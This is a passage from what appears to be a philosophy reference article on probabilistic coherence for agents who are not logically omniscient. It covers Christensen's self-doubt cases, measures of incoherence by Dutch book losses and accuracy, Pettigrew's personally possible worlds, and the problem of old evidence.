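Even if she doubts only T, the problem spreads to her other bets. Suppose her credence is 0.01 in "not T" and 0.7 in rain. Because T is a logical truth, "T is false or it will rain" is equivalent to "it will rain". But a ticket on the longer sentence looks slightly better to her, since it also pays if her proof is wrong. If she prices it higher, she gives the same option two different values. If she prices both tickets at 70 cents, she violates additivity, which requires a credence of 0.71 in the longer sentence because "not T" is incompatible with rain.

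Christensen argues that Hana's proof of T doesn't entitle her to dismiss M, even though it gives her the best possible reason to believe T and also proves that M is false. He supports this with a case where the doubt is stronger. Suppose a trusted colleague tells Hana that her friend Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes frequent reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and the only thing most of them notice is sweaty palms. Hana had coffee with Jocko before she wrote the proof, and her palms are sweating. In fact she is one of the 1% who are immune, and her proof is flawless. If a correct proof entitled her to dismiss M before, it entitles her to dismiss it now, which seems absurd. Christensen grants that she is better placed than someone whose proof contains an error, but thinks she would still be irrational to ignore her colleague.

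### An ideal agent with doubts about itself

Unlike Hana, who is human, an ideal agent might avoid her problem by being certain that it is perfect. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel described "ideal intellects" that have this certainty, and noted that an agent without it can lose money. A coherent agent who is not sure that she is coherent will accept less than the full payout to sell a bet that pays if she is coherent. Anybody who can inspect her credences knows that she will lose.

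Christensen replies that logic does not guarantee this loss, because the loss depends on what her credences are, which is a contingent fact. Mahtani reaches the same verdict about Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is 0.75, though she is only 80% sure that this is her credence. Charlotte will sell a ticket for 80 pence that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and she will lose 20 pence. On Mahtani's test she isn't incoherent, because she would make money on the bet if "credence" meant something else.

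It is also unclear how an ideal agent could become certain that its reasoning is perfect. Logical omniscience does not include knowledge of empirical facts, and how well an agent reasons is an empirical matter. Having made no mistakes so far does not rule out making one later. Introspection doesn't help either, because an agent with impaired reasoning can feel perfectly lucid.

The agent might try to be certain of T, and so certain that M is false, while staying modest about its abilities in general. Christensen supposes that it does this for 10,000 theorems. It would be certain that it had accepted 10,000 theorems in a row without once being misled into a falsehood. If it has only moderate confidence in its ability to recognize theorems, it must attribute this to extraordinary luck. It cannot use the 10,000 successes as evidence of ability, because it has no independent check on them. That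 would be like testing a fuel gauge against fuel levels read from that same gauge.

Christensen compares a supposedly ideal agent with no opinions about its own thinking to someone who is certain it is four o'clock because her watch shows that time, and who has never considered that watches can be wrong. Her certainty is a failing even if the watch is accurate.

Christensen concludes that three ideals for an agent's beliefs conflict: they should respect logic, be proportioned to the evidence, and fit the agent's view of how reliably it formed them. An agent with limited information seems bound to violate at least one of these. He names this after Murphy's Law because the mere possibility of a mistake in thinking about a theorem means that the agent falls short of some ideal. Either the agent is certain of the theorem and ignores the chance of a mistake, or it is uncertain and fails to respect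 logic. He still counts coherence as an ideal, but one that others can outweigh, much as a scientist may accept a less simple theory because it fits the data better.

The standard theory cannot describe how Hana should respond to the news about the coffee. A coherent agent assigns T probability 1 whatever the evidence, so nothing Hana's colleague says could lower it.

### Replies to Christensen

Smithies accepts that Hana should lose confidence in T but denies that an ideal agent should. In his view, the drug does not weaken anyone's justification for T, which comes from the logical fact itself. The news still prevents Hana from using that justification, because her habits of thought are not sensitive enough to logic. If she dismissed the warning, she would be relying on a habit that could just as easily have made her certain of a botched proof. An ideal agent has no such habit because it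 responds perfectly to the logical facts, so it can stay certain of T and infer that M is false. On this account, Murphy's Law applies to people like Hana but not to ideal agents.

The ideal agent still has strong evidence that it took the drug, and Smithies thinks it must take that evidence into account. On his view, it should be certain that T is true but also believe that it probably reached T by bad reasoning. He finds it acceptable to hold both beliefs, because doubts about how one arrived at a belief are no reason to give it up if one is certain it is true.

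Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, finds it irrational, because the agent has to credit itself with luck. He also objects to what Smithies says about people like Hana, arguing that if someone has a justification for a belief, it must be possible at least in principle for her to use it. A baseball fan may believe out of wishful thinking that his team will win, even though he also has good evidence that it will. He could in principle have relied on that evidence, even if he is psychologically incapable of doing so, because nothing in the evidence prevents it. Hana's evidence does prevent her from using her justification, so it is odd to say that she still has a complete justification for certainty.

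Smithies had already rejected a simpler version of this principle. If you see a hen with 48 speckles, he argued, your experience justifies the belief that it has 48, even if you cannot tell 48 from 47 at a glance. But your eyesight and attention are the obstacle here, and Skipper's version sets such limits aside, so the example does not refute it.

The complaint about luck seems the more serious one for ideal agents. After 10,000 theorems, Smithies's agent could be certain it was right every time and also think it had probably reasoned badly throughout. A person who said this about her own record would sound confused. Smithies can answer that no person has the agent's perfect sensitivity to logic. But the agent does not know it has this sensitivity, and its evidence suggests that it doesn't.

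Skipper goes further than Christensen and concludes that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience. Either view is a problem for Zynda's argument, which assumed that an ideal agent would price one option in two ways only if it failed to notice an equivalence. An ideal agent in Hana's position has proved that her two tickets on rain are equivalent, but it may still price them differently because it takes seriously the evidence that its proof is faulty.

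Zynda could avoid this by stipulating that his ideal agent has no doubts about its own reasoning. Christensen allows such stipulations. He notes that Dutch book arguments often assume an agent who cares only about money, though nobody thinks such an agent is especially rational. The assumption isolates one connection between belief and preference. With self-doubt set aside in the same way, an agent's incoherence can again be evidence of a logical mistake. But Christensen thinks an agent that disregards good evidence of its own fallibility is not ideally rational.

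## Why an unreachable ideal might matter, and how to measure distance from it

Most people who wrote down their opinions on a hundred questions about the next election and the economy would find that some of those opinions clash. Many would give up before removing every clash, so they would be incoherent both before and after the attempt. Christensen still counted coherence as an ideal, though one that other ideals can outweigh. Why should an ideal matter to people who can't reach it?

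### Two objections to an ideal nobody can reach

Foley (1993) and Alvin Plantinga's *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality* (1993) both object that appeals to ideal rationality do not rescue probabilism. If coherence is a duty, probabilism is implausible, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". A woman who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning man, though she may have a duty to call for help. Likewise, people have no duty to be certain of every logical truth they consider if nobody can be.

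If coherence is only a standard for judging credences, as a probabilist can reply, and nobody has a duty to meet it, then probabilism seems irrelevant, because everyone fails. If a school failed every pupil who scored less than 100%, its results wouldn't separate good pupils from bad ones. Similarly, the axioms of probability class both a careful thinker with one small clash in her credences and a man who picks his at random as incoherent, and don't distinguish between them any further.

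Plantinga accepted that a perfect intellect would be coherent, but he denied that much follows for anyone else. An ideal world would have no Red Cross, but nobody concludes that we should close it. He also argued that there is nothing wrong with a well-maintained Model T Ford just because newer cars are faster. Sobel had written that any compromise with intellectual perfection is in a sense degrading. Plantinga thought that adopting goals unsuited to one's powers was hubris, and compared it to a weak basketball player attempting fancy dunks again and again because Michael Jordan does.

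Plantinga also thought that trying to be coherent would often make people less rational. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it is necessarily true, so the strictest version of the second axiom requires a credence of 1 or 0 in it. Plantinga had little idea whether it was true, and gave some credence to each side. He wanted to believe such claims only as firmly as they were obvious to him, well supported, or endorsed by people who know. To be coherent, he would have had to pick a side and be more certain than that aim allowed.

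Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, makes a similar complaint about regularity, the principle that no coherent hypothesis should have a probability of zero, which looks like a formal version of open-mindedness. Only a logically omniscient agent could always follow this principle while also giving every contradiction a probability of zero, because doing both requires telling coherent hypotheses from hidden contradictions. On a common view, humility includes recognizing that one is not logically omniscient. Greco concludes that regularity is a poor model of human humility, whatever its merits for ideal thinkers.

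### The machinist

Zynda replied to Foley and Plantinga that an unattainable ideal can still matter if it lets us make sense of better and worse approximations to it. His example was a machinist who gets an order for a cylindrical part. However skilled she is, and however good her lathe, the part will never be a perfect cylinder. The specification is still useful to her because some parts come closer to it than others. If she gets a better lathe, she ought to cut better parts, and the manufacturer has a reason to look for a better lathe. Zynda thought coherence has the same role for thinkers. We ought to become more coherent as our abilities improve, and this gives us a reason to improve them.

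This answers the first objection well, because what the machinist ought to do depends on what her equipment allows. It could also answer the second, since the specification does more than divide parts into perfect and imperfect ones.

Plantinga's Red Cross example is less of a problem for Zynda than it first appears. An ideal world would have no Red Cross, but closing ours would not bring the real world closer to that ideal, because wars and floods would continue and their victims would lose the help. Likewise, someone who picks a side on Goldbach's conjecture copies the ideal thinker's confidence without having the knowledge that justifies it. Zynda can agree that we should not imitate an ideal in this way.

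But the reply is incomplete without an account of which incoherent credences are closer to coherence, and a reason to think that closer is better. A rounder machine shaft is better because it turns with less friction. It is much less obvious why a small departure from coherence is better than a large one.

### Counting the coherent parts

Suppose Iris has a credence of 0.5 that her train will be late and 0.6 that it will not. These credences add up to 1.1, when they should add up to 1. Karl has a credence of 0.9 in each, so his total of 1.8 is much further from 1.

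Zynda developed a theory of belief functions that allows for incoherence, and used it to order these functions from less to more coherent. His ordering depends on which parts of a person's credences are coherent. It cannot separate Iris from Karl, because the same parts of their credences are coherent. For both of them, each credence is coherent by itself, but the two together are not.

The philosopher Julia Staffel objected that the size of the discrepancy should count. A woman might have opinions on twenty unrelated claims, with her credences in each claim and its negation adding up to 1.001. A man might be perfectly coherent about nineteen of those claims but have a credence of 0.9 in both the twentieth and its negation. He ranks as closer to coherence on Zynda's ordering because more of his credences fit together, but most people would say that she is closer.

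Zynda himself noted in a footnote that someone whose credences were thoroughly incoherent, but everywhere numerically close to coherent ones, would do very badly on his account. He thought "more coherent" had two senses, both worth developing. He may be right, but the machinist's case depends on the numerical sense, because a shaft that is off by a thousandth of a millimetre along its whole length is usually better than one that is perfect except for a single large dent.

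### Measuring incoherence by betting losses

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measured incoherence by the money an agent is sure to lose. If Iris buys a $1 ticket on *q* for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on "not *q*" for 60 cents, she pays $1.10 and collects $1 whether or not *q* is true. Her sure loss of 10 cents can't measure her incoherence by itself, because a bookmaker could turn it into $100 by multiplying every price and prize by a thousand. So they divided the loss by the total amount at stake, counting the prize on each ticket as its stake. Iris's rate of loss is 10 cents out of $2, or 0.05.

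The degree of incoherence is the highest rate that a bookmaker can achieve. Against Iris, the bookmaker does best with equal prizes. If the ticket on "not *q*" paid $1.10 instead of $1, she would pay 66 cents for it and $1.16 in all. She would collect either $1 or $1.10, so she would be sure to lose at least 6 cents on stakes of $2.10, a rate of about 0.03.

Staffel found a fault in this measure too. Lena has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, but her other credences are coherent. Max has the same credences about rain, and also has a credence of 0.6 that the match will go ahead and 0.6 that it will not. Max seems clearly more incoherent than Lena. But a bookmaker can win 20 cents from Lena on stakes of $2 and 40 cents from Max on stakes of $4, so the rate of loss is 0.1 for both.

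This happens because the measure divides the loss by the total stakes. When a bookmaker combines two Dutch books like these, the combined rate of loss is never higher than the larger of the two separate rates. He does best by exploiting only the agent's worst clash, so the others have no effect on the measure. Max could correct his credences about the match and his degree of incoherence would stay at 0.1. This makes the measure of little use for deciding whether somebody's reasoning has improved.

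Schervish and his colleagues also considered dividing the loss by the largest single stake instead of the total. This avoids the problem, since it gives 0.2 for Lena and 0.4 for Max. For Iris it gives 0.1, which is also the smallest total amount by which she would have to change her credences to make them coherent. The highest loss per largest stake always equals this smallest total change, so it also measures distance from coherence.

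### Distance from coherence and distance from the truth

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) points out that a person who learns that her beliefs are incoherent may want to move to the closest coherent set. The same problem arises for someone combining conflicting forecasts from several experts, and for a market maker who wants to quote prices that nobody can exploit. But there is more than one way to measure closeness. If Iris counts the total change in her credences, she can reach coherence by taking 0.1 off either credence or by splitting that reduction between them, and all these changes are equally small.

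Squared distance gives a single answer. It is the sum of the squares of the changes, so it penalizes one large change more than two small ones with the same total. Taking 0.1 off one credence gives a squared distance of 0.01. Taking 0.05 off each gives 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005, which is the smallest possible. The nearest coherent credences are therefore 0.45 in *q* and 0.55 in "not *q*".

Squares are also a common way to measure how far credences are from the truth. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed them in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. The error of a credence is its distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. If the train is late, Iris's errors are 0.5 and 0.6, and the sum of their squares is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. If it is on time, her errors are 0.5 and 0.4, and the sum is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The table compares her credences with four alternatives.

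| Credence in *q* | Credence in "not *q*" | Squared distance from coherence | Squared error if *q* is true | Squared error if *q* is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.00125 | 0.60625 | 0.40625 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row has a smaller error than the first whether or not the train is late. Iris's credences are therefore accuracy-dominated, which means another set of credences is closer to the truth in every possible case, and she can know this without knowing anything about trains.

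The choice of squares matters because, under some measures of error, agents expect to do better by exaggerating their credences. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.7 in rain. If she measures error by the plain difference between credence and truth, she expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from her current credence, but only 0.3 from a credence of 1. With squared error, she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from her current credence and more from any other. A measure is called strictly proper if coherent agents always expect their own credences to have less error than any alternative.

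In 1998, James Joyce began a line of argument that bases probabilism on accuracy. Under a broad family of strictly proper measures of error, including squared error, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that accuracy-dominates it, meaning that the coherent set has less error in every possible case. No set accuracy-dominates a coherent one. If one did, an agent with the coherent credences would expect the other set to have less error than her own, and a strictly proper measure rules that out.

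The argument from accuracy applies to some agents that the argument from logical error doesn't apply to. Clara made no implicit logical error when she valued bets by Schmeidler's rule. But her credences were 0.2 in five, 0.2 in six and 0.3 in "five or six", which are incoherent. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and their squared error is 1/300 smaller than hers whatever the die shows. The argument from accuracy even applies to the Zen monk who has beliefs and no preferences, because it doesn't involve bets or choices.

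This gives probabilists a second reason to value coherence, but it doesn't support Zynda's explanation of what goes wrong when an ideal agent is incoherent.

### Moving straight towards coherence

Iris can benefit without becoming fully coherent. In 2017 Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved that if an agent moves her credences any part of the way in a straight line toward the nearest coherent ones, they become less incoherent and more accurate in every possible case. The result requires the distance to match the measure of error, as squared distance matches squared error. It also requires the measure of error to be convex, which means that a credence halfway between two others never has more error than the average of their errors.

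The second row of the table shows Iris halfway along her line. Her squared error there is 0.00375 lower than at the start in both cases, so half of the change gives her three quarters of the possible improvement of 0.005. The remaining 0.00125 equals her squared distance from coherence at that point, just as 0.005 equaled her squared distance at the start.

No alternative could guarantee Iris an improvement of more than 0.005. We can see why by considering a coherent agent with credences of 0.45 in *q* and 0.55 in "not *q*".

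1. This agent's estimate of the squared error of Iris's credences is 0.45 × 0.61 + 0.55 × 0.41 = 0.5.
2. The agent's estimate of its own squared error is 0.45 × 0.605 + 0.55 × 0.405 = 0.495.
3. Because squared error is strictly proper, no other pair of credences has an estimate below 0.495.
4. If some pair were better than Iris's by more than 0.005 in both cases, its estimate would be below 0.495. So there is no such pair.

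The same equality holds for the whole family of measures, including those that are not convex. An agent's degree of incoherence, measured by the matching distance, is the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy that she is missing out on. This supplies what Zynda's reply lacked, since less coherent credences miss out on more guaranteed accuracy, just as a less perfect cylinder causes more friction.

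Moving along the line also reduces what a bookmaker can take from Iris. At the halfway point her two tickets cost $1.05, so her sure loss falls from 10 cents to 5. De Bona and Staffel showed in 2018 that there is always a way to approach coherence that both increases accuracy and reduces vulnerability to Dutch books.

In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Jason Konek (2022) agrees that a Dutch book is a sure sign that credences guide action worse than they need to, but he denies that the size of the loss measures how badly they guide it. That seems right. Someone who is wrongly certain which platform his train leaves from may be coherent, and so immune to Dutch books, but he will still miss the train. Konek therefore uses strictly proper measures for practical value as well as accuracy. He shows that if the two measures are similar enough, some small move towards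 coherence is sure to increase both accuracy and practical value.

### Other routes to coherence

The theorem about straight lines does not cover every way of becoming more coherent. People who notice that two of their credences clash often correct only one. If Iris lowers her credence in *q* to 0.4 and leaves her credence in "not *q*" at 0.6, she becomes perfectly coherent, but her squared error rises from 0.61 to 0.72 if the train is late (fourth row of the table). If she instead lowers only her credence in "not *q*", to 0.5, she also becomes perfectly coherent, but her error rises from 0.41 to 0.5 if the train is on time.

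A change that isn't safe in every case may still be a good gamble. Suppose Iris got the 0.5 from a year of punctuality records and the 0.6 from a vague feeling that today would go well. She has good reason to keep the 0.5 and correct the 0.6. Moving to the nearest coherent credences would treat both figures alike, so she would adjust a well-supported credence to accommodate a hunch. De Bona and Staffel's theorem identifies which changes are safe, but her evidence may support a different one.

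Comparing people is harder still. Nora has a credence of 0.2 in *q* and 0.81 in "not *q*", which add up to 1.01, so she is much less incoherent than Iris. But if the train is late, her squared error is about 1.30, more than twice Iris's 0.61. Neither woman's credences dominate the other's. Nora is better in one respect, because she misses out on less guaranteed accuracy, but whether that matters in itself is a matter of judgment.

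One reason to think it does is that turning down a certain extra $90 seems a worse decision than turning down a certain extra $1, even if the person who turns down the $90 ends up richer for other reasons. But this shows at most that Nora's credences have less of one kind of fault. It doesn't follow that anyone should prefer her forecasts to Iris's.

### When one coin toss reverses the ranking

Boris Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that measures of incoherence can rank people by luck. He imagines two agents who are unsure of the chance θ, between 0 and 1, that a coin lands tails. Each agent's credences form a curve over the possible values of θ, and the area under the curve should be 1. The first agent's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area. The second agent's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π. Both agents are incoherent, but the second is less so, because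 dividing her curve by π would make it coherent, while no division would give the first agent's curve a finite area.

They toss the coin once, and each updates by multiplying the height of the curve at every point by the chance of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads.

| | First agent's area | Second agent's area |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | π |
| After tails | infinite | π/2 |
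| After heads | 1 | π/2 |

The second agent is still less incoherent if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, the first agent becomes perfectly coherent, and so more coherent than the second. Babic thinks that which agent we judge more rational should not depend on how the coin lands, since both agents responded to the evidence in the same way and neither controlled the coin.

Part of this result comes from the way the agents update. Bayesians normally finish by dividing the curve by its area, which makes the area 1 again. Without that step, even a coherent agent can become incoherent. For example, a flat curve of height 1 has an area of 1, but after one toss its area is only 1/2. Babic leaves the step out because it would immediately remove every finite error in the area, leaving no degrees of this kind of incoherence to compare. It would then matter only whether the area is finite.

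De Bona and Staffel have proposed a different rule, under which incoherent agents would plan their updates so that the sure loss a bookmaker could inflict on them never increases. Evidence would then never make an agent more incoherent, although an agent who starts out more incoherent than another might still end up less so by improving faster.

Babic's objection is stronger against ranking people than against ranking their credences. If a machinist cuts a good cylinder by luck, it is still a good cylinder. Similarly, the first agent's credences are coherent after heads, and a student who guesses that Peirce's law is a logical truth has the coherent credence, but neither result is evidence of good reasoning.

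### The price of coherence

Becoming more coherent takes time and effort. Plantinga pointed out that if he spent too long looking for incoherence in his credences, he would have little time left to learn new truths or think about those he already knew. David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, goes further and argues that methods that produce more accurate judgements are often less coherent.

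He begins with a decision about cars. Car A costs $19,000 and has a safety rating of 4 stars, car B costs $18,600 and has 2.5 stars, and car C costs $17,800 and has 1 star. A buyer who always takes the cheapest car has consistent preferences, but will choose a much less safe car to save a few hundred dollars. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and compares safety instead. She chooses A over B and B over C. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she chooses C over A, which makes her preferences circular. Her method is less coherent than always taking the cheapest car, but it usually leads to better decisions.

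Thorstad finds the same pattern in judgements of fact. Suppose you shop every week for your aunt and have to judge which of two cereals she would prefer. You could apply one quick rule every time, such as comparing only their quality. Or you could think carefully on the first visit, then rely on your memory of that judgement and reconsider it occasionally. If the better cereal slowly becomes smaller and more expensive, the second method will eventually lead you to the right answer. But your new judgement may contradict last week's, even though nothing about the cereals or your aunt has changed since then. The quick rule keeps your judgements consistent because it leaves out size and price.

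This seems to conflict with De Bona and Staffel's theorem. Staffel also proved that whenever one set of credences dominates another in accuracy, it is less incoherent, so accuracy and coherence can hardly be opposites. Thorstad answers that the tradeoff arises in choosing a method for forming credences. Once Iris has her credences, she can improve them by moving straight towards coherence. But the method that makes clashes least likely might have given her credences much further from the truth, so it doesn't follow that she should have used it.

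His examples show that such tradeoffs can occur, and he claims only that they often do. Measuring how often would require tracking the accuracy and coherence of a person's judgements over a lifetime, which he calls "harrowing". The examples also involve choices and yes-or-no judgements, where it is easier to produce a contradiction than a precise degree of incoherence. The examples still refute the idea that people should always think in whatever way makes them most coherent.

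### Not knowing which way to move

Thinkers often can't measure how far their credences are from coherence. That distance is zero exactly when the credences are coherent, so calculating it is at least as hard as checking for coherence, which can take more steps than any computer could complete.

Suppose Leo has a credence of 0.5 in a sentence with sixty different letters and 0.5 in its negation. The sentence is a logical truth, but nobody has proved it. The only coherent credences are 1 in the sentence and 0 in its negation, so his squared distance from coherence is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Iris's was 0.005. By this measure Leo is a hundred times as incoherent as Iris, although she could have found her mistake by adding two numbers, and finding his with a truth table would take a fast computer decades.

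De Bona and Staffel's theorem also applies to Leo. Moving his credences a little towards 1 and 0 would make them more accurate in every logically possible case. But he can't be certain of this until he has ruled out every case in which the sentence is false, so he can't tell whether to move towards 1 and 0 or towards 0 and 1. If he adopted either pair, he would think himself equally likely to end up with a squared error of 0 or of 2, so his expected error would be 1, twice the 0.5 he is sure of if he stays where he is. By his own estimate, he does better to remain undecided, as Plantinga did about Goldbach's conjecture.

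## Coherence over the possibilities an agent has not ruled out

Leo was undecided about an unproved logical truth because he had not ruled out that it was false. Under the ordinary definition of coherence, he is still incoherent if a Dutch book loses him money in every logically possible case, even if he cannot tell which cases those are. In 1967 Hacking proposed keeping the rest of the definition but treating a loss as sure only if it occurs in every world the agent has not ruled out.

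The Dutch book argument allows this because it requires us to specify which worlds count. We can derive the ordinary probability axioms only if we count no worlds except logically possible ones, and we need to count all of those to prove the converse, that coherent prices avoid a sure loss. Philosophers therefore usually count exactly the logically possible worlds. If we also count impossible worlds, a sure loss becomes harder to arrange, so the argument rules out fewer credences.

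Hacking called a world the agent has not ruled out "personally possible", and Pettigrew used the term in defending the student. In each such world, every sentence the agent has a credence in is either true or false. Some personally possible worlds are logically impossible. For example, someone who has never seen a proof that the primes go on forever may still leave open a world where arithmetic's axioms all hold and yet one prime is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of an impossible world, including a way things could not have been and a world where the laws of logic fail.

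Pettigrew defines these worlds by what a person has ruled out rather than by what she believes or knows, so that the theory of credence does not depend on a theory of full belief. How much she can rule out when she hears a piece of news depends on what she has already ruled out. For example, someone who hears that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup can rule out an English victory only if she has already ruled out the possibility that the tournament had two winners.

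### Ben's prices with one more world

Ben has a credence of 0.60 in *p*, "it will rain tomorrow", and 0.45 in (*p* → *q*) → *p*. The two sentences are equivalent, so his credences are incoherent by ordinary logic. But suppose he has not ruled out a world in which *p* is true and the longer sentence is false. The table gives a weight to each world he has not ruled out. It also shows what he gains or loses if he pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if *p* is true, and sells a similar ticket on the longer sentence for 45 cents. It then compares the squared error of his credences with that of the nearest pair that is coherent by ordinary logic, 0.525 in each sentence.

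| World | Weight | Gain in cents | Error of 0.60 and 0.45 | Error of 0.525 and 0.525 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.45 | −15 | 0.4625 | 0.45125 |
| Only *p* true | 0.15 | +85 | 0.3625 | 0.50125 |
| Both false | 0.40 | −15 | 0.5625 | 0.55125 |

The weights reproduce his credences, since *p* is true in the first two rows (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60) and the long sentence is true only in the first (0.45). In the second row, he collects a dollar on the ticket he bought and pays nothing on the one he sold, so he makes 85 cents. By his weights, the bets have an expected value of 0.15 × 85 − 0.85 × 15 = 0. They lose money in every logically possible world, but they make money in the second row, which Ben has not ruled out. The alternative credences are closer to the truth than his in the first and third rows but further from it in the second, so they do not accuracy-dominate his.

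Pettigrew rebuilds both arguments in this general form. De Finetti proved that credences avoid a sure loss over a given set of worlds exactly when some non-negative weights on those worlds add up to 1 and reproduce the credences. Nilsson's example failed this same test, but the table may now include extra rows. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the same condition determines which credences avoid accuracy dominance, for a broad family of strictly proper measures. The resulting norm is probabilism if the worlds are the logically possible ones, and a weaker norm that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism if they are the personally possible ones.

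The norm becomes stricter as a person learns more logic. Suppose Clara, with her credences of 0.2 in "five", 0.2 in "six" and 0.3 in "five or six", starts out knowing nothing about how the three sentences are related. Then there are eight open worlds, one for each way of making the sentences true or false, and any credences from 0 to 1 are acceptable. When she realizes that the third sentence is true exactly when at least one of the others is, four worlds remain. Her credence in "five or six" must now be at least as high as her credence in each of the others and no higher than their sum. Her 0.3 is still acceptable, with weights of 0.1 on both, 0.1 on five alone, 0.1 on six alone and 0.7 on neither. Once she rules out a die landing on two faces at once, her credence in "five or six" must be 0.4, given her other two credences. The real Clara presumably ruled that out long ago, so her credences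 violate the weaker norm as well as the ordinary one. But the betting version still depends on the package principle, which she could reject.

Personal Probabilism gives a reason to count Ben's two tickets as different options, since they pay different amounts in the middle row. He has then not set two prices for the same option. He would violate the norm only if he ruled out the middle row and kept both prices, which would make his error explicit. On this view, an implicit logical error is no longer a form of incoherence.

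### What Ben learns from a truth table

When Ben completes the truth table, he removes the world in which only *p* is true. The other two worlds have a total weight of 0.85. Dividing by that total gives him a credence of 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, in each sentence. This is conditioning, the usual Bayesian response to evidence, applied to a logical discovery in the same way as to an empirical one.

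Bayesians normally condition on a sentence in which the agent already has a credence. Ben has credences in *p* and in the long sentence but none in "these two are equivalent", so he rules out a world directly. Pettigrew's rule here, called superconditioning, requires that some set of weights reproduces the old credences and also yields the new ones when we drop the excluded worlds and rescale the rest. Pettigrew shows that anyone who plans to update in another way is vulnerable to a series of bets, some before the discovery and some after, that together lose money in every world she leaves open.

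The rule can leave a lot undecided. If Ben had also left open a world in which only the long sentence is true, many sets of weights would have fitted his credences. One set is 0.15 for both sentences, 0.45 for *p* alone, 0.30 for the long sentence alone and 0.10 for neither. With these weights, his credence in each sentence after he sees the truth table is 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. Other sets give values from 0.53 to 1.

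The first calculation also has the odd result of lowering Ben's credence in rain from 0.60 to 0.53, although a truth table contains no information about the weather. His credence falls because he excluded a world in which it rains. If the 0.60 came from a forecast and the 0.45 was a guess about a formula he could barely read, he would do better to keep the 0.60 and discard the 0.45. Superconditioning cannot treat the 0.45 as a mistake. It allows him to discard that number and keep the 0.60 only if his earlier weights were like those in the second set, which implies that he was 75% confident that the sentences would differ in truth value.

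### Old evidence

A problem in the philosophy of science gives a separate reason to allow uncertainty about logic. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that Bayesians seem unable to count this as support. For them, evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* if the credence in *h* given *e* is higher than the credence in *h* alone. If *e* is already certain, these two credences are equal.

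Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), blamed the problem of old evidence on the assumption of logical omniscience. Garber thought Einstein became more confident in general relativity because he discovered that it entails the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory. Garber also found it absurd to call people irrational for not knowing the least prime above a million when nobody calls them irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

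I. J. Good suggested that someone who learns that *h* entails *e* should set her credence in *e* given *h* to 1 and then restore coherence as best she can. This doesn't help with Mercury, because Einstein was already certain of *e* and would have had nothing to change. Garber instead proposed conditioning on the sentence "*h* entails *e*". To allow this, he replaced the scientific robot whose language can express everything with an agent whose small language is suited to one problem. In that language, "*h* entails *e*" is a single unit with no internal structure, so coherence does not force the agent's credence in it to be 0 or 1. To make the unit behave like entailment, Garber required the agent to be certain that *e* is true if *h* is true and *h* entails *e*. He proved that an agent who meets this condition can still be uncertain whether the entailment holds.

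His numerical example has an agent who is certain of *e* and divides the rest of her confidence as follows.

| | *h* is true | *h* is false |
|---|---|---|
| *h* entails *e* | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *h* does not entail *e* | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in *h* is 0.4. When she learns that *h* entails *e*, it rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

With other figures, her credence in *h* would have fallen. Discovering the entailment supports *h* only if she thought the entailment more likely if *h* is true than if *h* is false (here, 0.75 and about 0.17). It would be strange to think this if *h* were a hypothesis in biology and the evidence were Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Garber admitted that he could find no illuminating general account of when it is reasonable to think this. So he showed that old evidence can raise a coherent agent's credence, but not that it should have raised Einstein's.

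Garber's agent also has to know more than Pettigrew's, because she must be certain of every tautology in her small language. If *p* and *q* are the basic sentences of that language, Ben is still incoherent. Garber objected that Hacking's approach, which ties coherence to what each person knows about logic, sacrifices much of the theory's mathematical structure. Pettigrew's theorems recover some of that structure, since a person's credences must still fit a set of weights on her open worlds.

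### Support from implying the truth about the tides

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), tried to say when a discovered implication should count in favour of a theory. His example was Newton, who explained the tides by universal gravitation. Jeffrey doubted that Newton knew the details of the tides when he formulated his theory. But Newton could hope that the theory implied the truth about them, whatever it was, and he knew where to find people who could tell him.

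A physicist might have a credence of 0.4 that a theory is true and 0.8 that it implies a definite claim about the tides, and regard the theory's truth as independent of whether it implies such a claim. Her 0.8 is the sum of a credence of 0.5 that the theory implies a true claim and 0.3 that it implies a false one.

1. By independence, her credence that the theory is true and implies something about the tides is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.
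2. A true theory cannot imply a falsehood. So the whole 0.32 belongs to the case where the theory implies the truth.
3. If she learns that it does imply the truth, her credence in the theory becomes 0.32/0.5 = 0.64.

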